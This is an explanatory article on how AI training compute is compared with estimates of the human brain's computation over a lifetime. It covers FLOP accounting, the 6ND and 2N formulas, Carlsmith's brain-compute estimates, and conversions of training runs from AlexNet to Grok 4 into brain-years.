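# AI training compute and human lifetime experience: how they are compared, and when AI thinking would exceed human thinking

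## What is being compared?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in training one AI model. People who study AI progress often translate it into years of human life: they take a guess at how much computation a human brain gets through in a second, and divide. The same division, applied to the chips that run AI, turns the world's data centres into a number of human minds and, with a growth rate added, gives a date at which AI would do more thinking than all of humanity. For GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, the sum looks like this:

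2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^10 seconds, or about 630 years of brain activity

The figure of 2 × 10^25 is the total number of operations used to train GPT-4, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. The figure of 10^15 is a speed, measured in operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged it more likely than not that a computer this fast could perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

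Both numbers are rough estimates. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry because the figure rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. Epoch's 90% interval for speculative entries extends a factor of 31 in each direction, which alone would allow anything from 20 to nearly 20,000 years.

The division shows only that GPT-4's training used more computation than a person's brain does in a lifetime, if the brain estimate is about right. It doesn't show that GPT-4 learned more than a person does, or that AI systems do more useful thinking than people, which are separate claims that each need their own evidence.

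### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOP measures a total amount of computation and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), an explainer on compute accounting, gives the example of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15. In an hour it can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP. At its rated speed, a single H100 would therefore need about 640 years to repeat GPT-4's training. This is close to the brain's 630 years because the chip's rated speed happens to be almost equal to the central estimate for the brain.

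The notation 10^15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Dividing powers of ten means subtracting the exponents, so 10^25 divided by 10^15 is 10^10. Two powers of ten whose exponents differ by one look similar but differ by a factor of ten.

Many writers use "FLOPs" for both the total and the speed. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposed dropping the word for that reason, and the mistake it warns about does happen. In the forum thread *When will digital compute match the human brain?*, one participant set GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP beside a brain at 10^21 FLOP/s and asked whether GPT-4 was already past the threshold. The bigger exponent proves nothing, since one number is a total and the other is a speed. Dividing them properly gives 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours of brain activity. (10^21 is a very high figure for the brain: Carlsmith put the chance that a machine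 would need more than that at under 10%. But going from 630 years to an afternoon shows how much rides on the brain estimate.)

Some older papers give compute totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The central estimate for the brain is also 10^15 FLOP/s, so at that estimate a total in petaflop/s-days is the same number of brain-days.

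### Where 6ND and 2N come from

A language model is a very large formula that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the formula's adjustable numbers, and there are often many billions of them. The pieces of text, called tokens, are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and average about three quarters of an English word.

During training, the model predicts each next token in a large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the right token a little more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, with its parameters fixed.

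With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, two approximations cover most of the arithmetic:

- training costs about 6ND FLOP in total
- inference costs about 2N FLOP per token

Both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The 2 comes from two operations the computer does for each parameter as a token passes through the model. It multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, so N parameters require about 2N operations per token.

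Training includes that same forward pass and then a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter contributed to the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. For each layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, so that it can pass the error back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token, repeated for D tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, still builds its training totals for language models from the same factors.

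Chinchilla is a good worked example because its developers published both its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), it has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

- Training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 19 years of a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s.
- Inference: 2 × (7 × 10^10) = 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

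The approximations leave out the compute used for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, attention increases the compute for a forward pass by a fraction of roughly n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent one token). For a model with a width of 8,000 reading 10,000 tokens, the increase is about 10%. At 100,000 tokens, attention uses about as much compute as everything else combined.

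Another exception is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. N then has to be the number of active parameters, because the full count would overstate the compute. Some authors also halve every total by counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. Epoch AI counts them as two, to match how manufacturers state chip speeds.

Developers of the largest models often don't publish N and D. Estimators then calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they actually reached (typically 30 to 50% in large training runs). Epoch applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model whose developers reported about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, each with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At an assumed 30% utilisation, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly three months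 of brain time. The GPT-4 figure comes from a similar calculation, but with secondhand inputs instead of reported ones.

### Totals and rates

There are two different comparisons between AI and people here, and writers often run them together.

One comparison is between the total that goes into training a single model and the total that goes into a single human life. The quantity can be computation, as in the 630-year figure, or data, such as the number of words the model and the person have each taken in.

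The other comparison is between the current rate of thinking by all AI systems and the current rate by all people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on this kind of comparison. It argues that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive labour, and that overall growth will therefore jump once the AI total is comparable in size to the human total.

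*A Person of Compute*, a blog post by the programmer George Hotz, uses a person as the unit for both computing speed and total computation. Hotz assigns a person 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twenty times the central estimate used above. By this measure, the cluster that trained Meta's language model LLaMA was as fast as 32 people. It ran for about three weeks, so the training took about 2 person-years of computation. Converting between the speed and the total requires knowing how long the cluster ran.

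GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Fitting 630 brain-years into that time takes the speed of about 2,400 brains. GPT-4's training therefore exceeds any human lifetime several times over in total computation, but its rate matched only a tiny fraction of the world's eight billion people. That total is fixed, while the rates data centres can reach keep rising. Lee estimates that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size every month.

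The total computation used to train a model doesn't determine how much computation AI performs per second. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) includes in its calculations a small model with 1 billion parameters and 27.4 billion training tokens. By the 6ND formula, training it takes 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one brain performs in two days. If enough data centres ran copies of this model at a combined 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, AI would match the computation per second of the whole human population, despite the model's small training total. Equally, a model trained with thousands of brain-years of computation could run on a single server.

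Knowing a model's exact training compute isn't enough to work out how much compute it takes to run, because 6ND depends only on the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). The 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla could also train a model a tenth of the size on ten times the data. That smaller model would need a tenth as much compute per token to run, so the same chips could run ten times as many copies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio that produces the best predictions for a fixed amount of training compute, and it describes models that developers deliberately trained far beyond that ratio to keep them small and reduce the compute needed to run them.

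Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. The machines that trained a model could therefore, in the same amount of time and at the same efficiency, process about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Every copy of the model also starts with everything the training produced, whereas what one person learns over a lifetime has to be taught slowly to the next, and most of it is lost along the way. This is a large part of why a single large training run can matter when comparing the rates of AI and human thinking, even though it can't decide the comparison.

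Both comparisons also depend on which compute is counted. "Training compute" usually means the final training run only. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* states this explicitly, and adds that although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. When comparing rates of thinking, the difficulty is that not all chips are running finished models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how the largest developers divide their capacity among research, training and inference. Counting every chip as "AI thinking" gives a larger number than counting inference alone.

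### Four things to count

Whether AI has passed people, and by how much, depends on what one counts. One can compare computation, data, running copies or useful work, and the results for the same model can differ by several factors of ten.

Chinchilla's training used about as much computation as a human brain does in 19 years. Its training data was 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, about 7,600 years to read. Comparing by data therefore gives a figure about 400 times larger than comparing by computation. The data comparison has the advantage of not requiring a guess about the brain's speed, but it does require deciding what counts as data for a person, who takes in a great deal besides text.

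Counting running copies gives yet another comparison. A copy of Chinchilla writing ten tokens a second needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so hardware as fast as one brain could in principle run about 700 copies. This calculation doesn't settle whether to count them as one mind or 700. In practice, memory often limits the number of copies before computing speed does. According to an October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents based on frontier models, or billions, more than ten times as many, based on efficient open models.

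Useful work is what most people care about, but it is the hardest of the four to count, because it depends on which tasks the copies can do and how well they do them. More copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI's inference hardware could do the work of tens of millions of people, but only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could perform at the time.

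## How much computation does a human brain do in a lifetime?

The usual estimate is about 10^24 FLOP, which assumes the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or roughly 32 years. The speed is harder to estimate than the duration because brains, unlike chips, have no FLOP/s specification to look up. Most published estimates fall between 10^12 and 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Early estimates

In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the brain's 10^10 nerve cells each handle about 14 on-or-off signals a second, or roughly 10^11 bits per second in total. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed this and more than twenty later estimates, most of them informal.

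In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the thin layer in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He took the retina's function to be detecting edges and motion, estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 calculations per second to do the same, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. His estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. It also leaves out some of the retina's work, such as anticipating motion, adapting to different lighting and signaling that an expected stimulus is missing.

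Most other authors multiplied the number of connections between nerve cells by the activity at each connection. In a 1998 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10^11 nerve cells with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed 10^14 connections at 200 calculations a second each, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005, he gave an upper bound of 10^19 per second for simulating a particular personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for every signal. Kurzweil expected computers to reach brain-like power around 2020, according to Dettmers (2015).

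The estimates made by simple multiplication in Carlsmith's review range from 10^12 to 10^17. Most of that spread comes from different guesses about the number of connections and how often they carry signals. These estimates share the same basic approach, so a flaw in it would affect all of them, and their rough agreement isn't much evidence that they are right.

### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

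Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast AI. His background is in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts. He was looking for a speed at which a computer with the right software could do any cognitive task a brain can do. That speed may be higher than the minimum needed, and it is not an estimate of the brain's own speed, if the brain has one.

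He explains the difference with a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge can count the bricks in an existing one and learn that this many will do, though fewer might also do. If the existing bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear answer. Carlsmith finds four things that people could mean by the FLOP/s equivalent of a brain, each with its own problem:

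- The computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method at all. Studying one brain can't establish this minimum, because a more efficient method may exist.
- The computation needed to do them in a brain-like way. Somebody then has to decide how brain-like is enough, and no particular choice is obviously right.
- The computation needed by a system that engineers and training methods could actually produce. This depends on the state of AI research as well as on brains.
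- A rating for the brain on the analogy of a computer's rating. Carlsmith argues that this either collapses into one of the meanings above or raises new questions of its own.

The statement that a brain does 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime means that a computer just fast enough to do a brain's work would perform about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. The estimate doesn't assume that the brain does anything like floating-point arithmetic.

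### Counting synapses and spikes

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it usually triggers a release of chemicals that makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight.

Carlsmith puts most of his trust in what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling these signals. For something inside a cell to matter to what the brain does, it has to change the signals that the cell sends out. A model that gets the signals right can therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The core of the calculation is short:

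- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second
- at 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rate is much lower than the one Bostrom used, mainly because spikes take a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but they may favour the most active cells. Using 1 signal per second instead of 100 in Bostrom's calculation lowers his total to about 2.5 × 10^15.

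One FLOP per spike is enough if all that matters is adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds brain-inspired circuits, budgeted 40 FLOP to include how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith added a margin to reach the upper figure of 100.

The estimate depends heavily on counting computation only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not anything has happened there. With steps of a millisecond and one FLOP per update, this requires at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the idle updates as an inefficiency that better engineering could remove, and he says his estimate could be a few orders of magnitude too low if that is wrong.

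The receiving neuron also has to "decide" whether to fire. Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, so this might look like a rounding error, but a model may have to recompute the decision a thousand times a second while a typical synapse gets a spike once a second or less. The cost depends on how detailed a model of the neuron one thinks is necessary:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
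| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking model, 1 ms steps | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model of electrical currents through the cell membrane, 0.1 ms steps | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer artificial network fitted to a simulated neuron, 1 ms steps | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
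| Detailed simulation of the neuron's branches (very rough) | 10^13 | 10^24 |

Carlsmith stops at the Hodgkin-Huxley row, which he thinks already includes more detail than the brain's tasks require. He has the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree, though he found no consensus.

The estimate also has to include learning, since learning new tasks is one of the things brains do. Experience changes synaptic weights, and simple rules for this take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method used to train modern AI, would roughly double or triple the computation needed to run a network. Growing a new connection could take a lot of computation, but it happens rarely. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines that receive most synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith concluded that another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would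 probably cover learning, but called learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

That leaves hormones and other slow chemical signals, direct electrical connections between cells, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. These can matter a great deal to behaviour without taking much computation to model. Many of the chemical signals, for example, spread slowly and affect whole groups of neurons at once. Non-neuronal cells are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if they did most of the brain's information processing.

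The overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The ranges for synapses, firing and learning look almost identical because Carlsmith didn't derive them independently, so their agreement adds no support to the overall range. He began with one FLOP per spike and checked how much extra computation each complication might need.

### How much does one neuron compute?

The jump in the table from 10^17 to 2 × 10^21 comes from a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues. A neuron receives most of its signals on branches called dendrites, which pass them along to the cell body. Dendrites can also produce spikes of their own, and their response to several inputs at once can differ from the sum of their responses to each input alone. The team fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond, which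 required a network with seven layers. When they removed the NMDA receptor currents from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed its own network, the total for the brain would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the central estimate.

That number may be too high. Beniaguev and colleagues described it as an upper bound, since a more thorough search might find a smaller network. Their network also predicted a simulated neuron very precisely, and nobody knows how much of that precision the brain uses. Small models have done well on similar problems. In 2003, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed simulated neuron, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. In 2018, a model with one nonlinear step for the whole dendritic tree predicted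 the voltage of another simulated neuron with over 90% accuracy.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a more general argument for a low compute estimate, based on the shape of the dendrites. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOP to add them up and perhaps 10 more for a final nonlinear step, or 1,010 in total. If it instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more branch points than inputs, which limits how much branching can add. But the argument compares compute per time step, while Carlsmith counts synaptic compute per spike. If the branches need updating every millisecond while the synapses are mostly idle, a hundred branches per neuron could still raise the total a hundredfold.

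Even if predicting a neuron's behaviour does require the large network, that wouldn't show that the neuron has the network's abilities. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which was to train a single cortical neuron to classify handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the simple models miss something. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that it could work.

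The mechanistic method can greatly overestimate computation, as it would for a computer chip. An Nvidia V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip works might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times its real capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate is too high because a single useful operation takes many transistors. A useful operation in the brain could likewise take many neurons, which are noisy and often seem to work in groups. In local networks of thousands of neurons, most of the activity varies along only about ten dimensions. Carlsmith puts this at the top of his list of things to investigate further, and finds the case for estimates below his range stronger than the case for estimates above it.

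### Comparing brain regions with artificial systems

Moravec's approach requires knowing only what a region of the brain accomplishes and what share of the brain it makes up, not what happens inside a neuron. Carlsmith calls it the functional method and reworks it with newer models.

Newer models of the retina make estimates based on it less certain. Artificial networks that predict the activity of the retina's output cells would need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain multiplies the retina estimate by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether the scaling is by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. The result for the brain is 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s using Moravec's figure, or 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s using the newer models.

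Another estimate compares the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. Carlsmith then guesses how much more computation the network would need to be as good as a person (a factor of 100 as a middle value) and how much of the visual cortex works on this kind of task (1%, or about 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons). Multiplying by 100 and dividing by the share of the brain's neurons gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. More extreme guesses give 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. He describes these inputs as "very made-up". The answer falls in the mechanistic range, but this is weak support, because guesses this loose could have given very different answers.

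### Limits from energy and communication

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10^21 operations per second if each erased a single bit. The limit falls to about 10^21 for 8-bit arithmetic and about 10^19 for multiplication as today's digital circuits do it.

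Landauer's principle doesn't strictly cap the requirement, because the brain may not work through anything like FLOP, and a computation can in theory be arranged to erase very few bits. But real cells seem to use far more energy than the physical minimum. A 1998 estimate in Carlsmith's notes says synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy per bit than that minimum. On that estimate, 20 watts would support fewer than 10^17 bits a second. Carlsmith finds arguments based on the energy biological hardware actually uses more convincing than Landauer's principle alone, and they are part of why he thinks a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s is unlikely.

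The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how much information moves around it. AI Impacts, a research group, measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark for how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. The group counted each spike crossing a synapse as following one link and estimated that the brain runs at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. The eight top supercomputers it examined had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

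The weak point is the assumption that the brain balances arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do. Engineers chose that balance to suit the programs supercomputers run, while the brain evolved under different constraints. Christiano also compared communication, but with a single V100, and judged the brain's to be similar or worse. That would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less, so the same method gives answers at least a hundred times apart. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate and gave the method little attention.

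His central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s rests mainly on the synapse count. No working model of a nervous system has confirmed the estimate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

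### Higher and lower estimates

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the central value. The estimate matters to their forecast because they are forecasting AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and a more powerful brain is more expensive to match. They give a 16% chance that running a human-equivalent AI will cost under $25 an hour by 2043, assuming the necessary algorithms exist.

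They think AI might need much less computation than the brain or much more, with an 80% chance that the amount is within a factor of 10,000 either way. That range runs from 10^16 to 10^25, so Carlsmith's 10^15 falls a little below it.

The estimate at the other end comes from the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, a long forum post on the brain as a computing device. The post's author says there that about 1,000 GPUs (the chips used for most AI work) could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, if anyone knew the brain's algorithms. That averages one GPU per brain, or roughly 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s depending on the chip.

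These two views also disagree about how energy-efficient computers already are compared with brains. If a whole chip system draws a kilowatt per copy, the *Brain Efficiency* figure implies that a computer is about 100 times less efficient than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that today's hardware is about 100,000 times less efficient. Most of that gap comes from their different estimates of how much computation the brain does, since an estimate of 10^20 operations a second implies that the brain does far more with each watt.

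Dettmers also arrived at about 10^21 FLOP/s, by counting possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. Estimates that count molecular activity rise with the level of detail. Those based on interactions between proteins, or on microtubules (tiny tubes that help give cells their structure), come to 10^21 operations per second. Henry Markram, who led a large brain-simulation project, has suggested 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for simulating the brain's molecules in real time, and Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10^43 for following the random behaviour of single molecules. Figures like these describe how much computation it would take to simulate brain matter. Simulating a V100 molecule by molecule would give a similarly high figure, which would not measure how fast the chip multiplies.

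Some support for a high figure comes from an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on copying whole brains into software. The poll favoured a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons (10^18 FLOP/s) and the cell's metabolism (10^25 FLOP/s). But the attendees were not a random sample, and a faithful copy of a particular brain may need more detail than a machine that does the same tasks.

### From a speed to a lifetime

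A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that makes 3.16 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and the lifetime total depends on which years and hours count:

| Years | All hours | Waking hours only (16 a day) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 32 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 80 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Eighteen years is the natural period to use for the computation that goes into raising a competent adult, and eighty years for a whole life. The 32-year figure is used only because it is about 10^9 seconds, a round number. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used 10^24 FLOP, a figure for the computation a brain does while growing up, as one guess at the computation needed to train human-level AI.

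Leaving out sleep makes sense when comparing experience, because a sleeping person takes in very little, but it makes less sense when estimating computation, because neurons keep firing during sleep. In recordings from rats, dendrites produced spikes several times as often as cell bodies did, even in deep sleep.

None of these choices moves the total by more than a factor of seven. The speed can move it by millions, as the main estimates show when each runs for the same 10^9 seconds:

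| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up | 10^14 | 10^23 |
| Carlsmith, central value | Computation more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic range | Spikes at synapses, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| AI Impacts | Communication, converted at a supercomputer's ratio | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
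| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Computation attributed to the brain itself | 10^20 to 10^21 | 10^29 to 10^30 |

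## How many years of human experience does one training run equal, counted in computation?

To convert a training run into years of brain activity, divide its training compute by the operations one brain gets through in a year:

years = training compute ÷ (brain estimate × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds)

At 10^15 FLOP/s, the central brain estimate, a year comes to 3.16 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest run with a published estimate is the one for Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so:

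5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.16 × 10^22) ≈ 16,000 years

That is 500 lifetimes of 32 years, or about 880 childhoods of 18 years. The formula counts all 24 hours of the day. Counting only 16 waking hours would raise the answer to about 24,000 years.

The table applies the same formula to some earlier models. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the brain times are calculated from them.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Brain time at 10^15 FLOP/s |
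| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (image recognition) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 8 minutes |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 hours |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 22 days |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 630 years |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 6,700 years |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 11,000 years |
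| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 years |

(Epoch's unrounded figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, which would make it 665 years.)

In Epoch's data, Google's T5-11B was the first model to pass one brain-year, in October 2019. Google's FLAN 137B was the first to pass a 32-year lifetime, in September 2021. It used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 63 brain-years.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, may have been larger. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained it on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days. Infobae doesn't specify the chip. If they were H100s running at 30 to 50% of their rated speed, the run would equal 7,000 to 16,000 brain-years. If they were Nvidia's newer GB200s, which are about two and a half times as fast, it would equal 18,000 to 41,000.

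### Which errors matter

Most of these compute figures are estimates based on indirect evidence. Epoch AI says its estimate for Grok 4 rests largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". When a developer discloses too little about hardware or data, Epoch can sometimes infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

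Epoch's revisions also indicate how far off these estimates can be. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 2,000 brain-years. Epoch later more than tripled that estimate. It lowered its estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or from about 15,000 brain-years to 11,000, even though it had rated the first figure "high-precision".

These are small errors compared with the uncertainty about the brain. Every factor of ten in the brain estimate changes the answer by a factor of ten in the opposite direction:

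| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 63,000 years | 1.6 million years |
| 10^15 | 630 years | 16,000 years |
| 10^17 | 6 years | 160 years |
| 10^21 | 5.6 hours | 6 days |

The rows for 10^13 and 10^17 are the ends of Carlsmith's range, and the last row is the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders'.

The ratio between two models' training computation doesn't depend on the estimate of the brain's computation. For example, Grok 4's training used about 25 times as much computation as GPT-4's.

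We can also calculate how fast a brain would have to be for a training run to equal one lifetime of computation. For Grok 4 and a lifetime of 10^9 seconds (32 years), this break-even speed is 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Grok 4's training therefore took more computation than a human lifetime across all of Carlsmith's range, but not on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimates. For GPT-4 the break-even speed is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's range, so it is less certain that its training exceeded a lifetime. For GPT-3 it is 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and training falls short of a lifetime at the central estimate.

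### Hotz's "person of compute"

George Hotz's unit gives a much lower figure for GPT-4. In *A Person of Compute*, he puts its training at about 100 person-years.

He puts a person at 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the combined rated speed of 64 Nvidia A100 chips, so the expected result is 630 ÷ 20, or about 32 person-years. The remaining factor of three comes from how he counts operations. In the one calculation he shows in full, for Meta's LLaMA, he multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed and the hours they ran, which gives the number of operations the hardware could have done. Epoch counts the operations that training actually performed, which is always fewer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

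Hotz doesn't show how he calculated his number for GPT-4, but leaked details of the hardware lead to the same one. OpenAI probably used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose analysis of the leak is cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

- Capacity: 25,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 390 people, for 90 to 100 days, is 96 to 107 person-years.
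- Operations performed: 2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (20 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 32 person-years.

On these figures, the chips averaged a little under a third of their rated speed. The gap between capacity and actual use is smaller for LLaMA, where Hotz's 2 person-years of capacity become about 0.9 based on Epoch's estimate of the operations performed.

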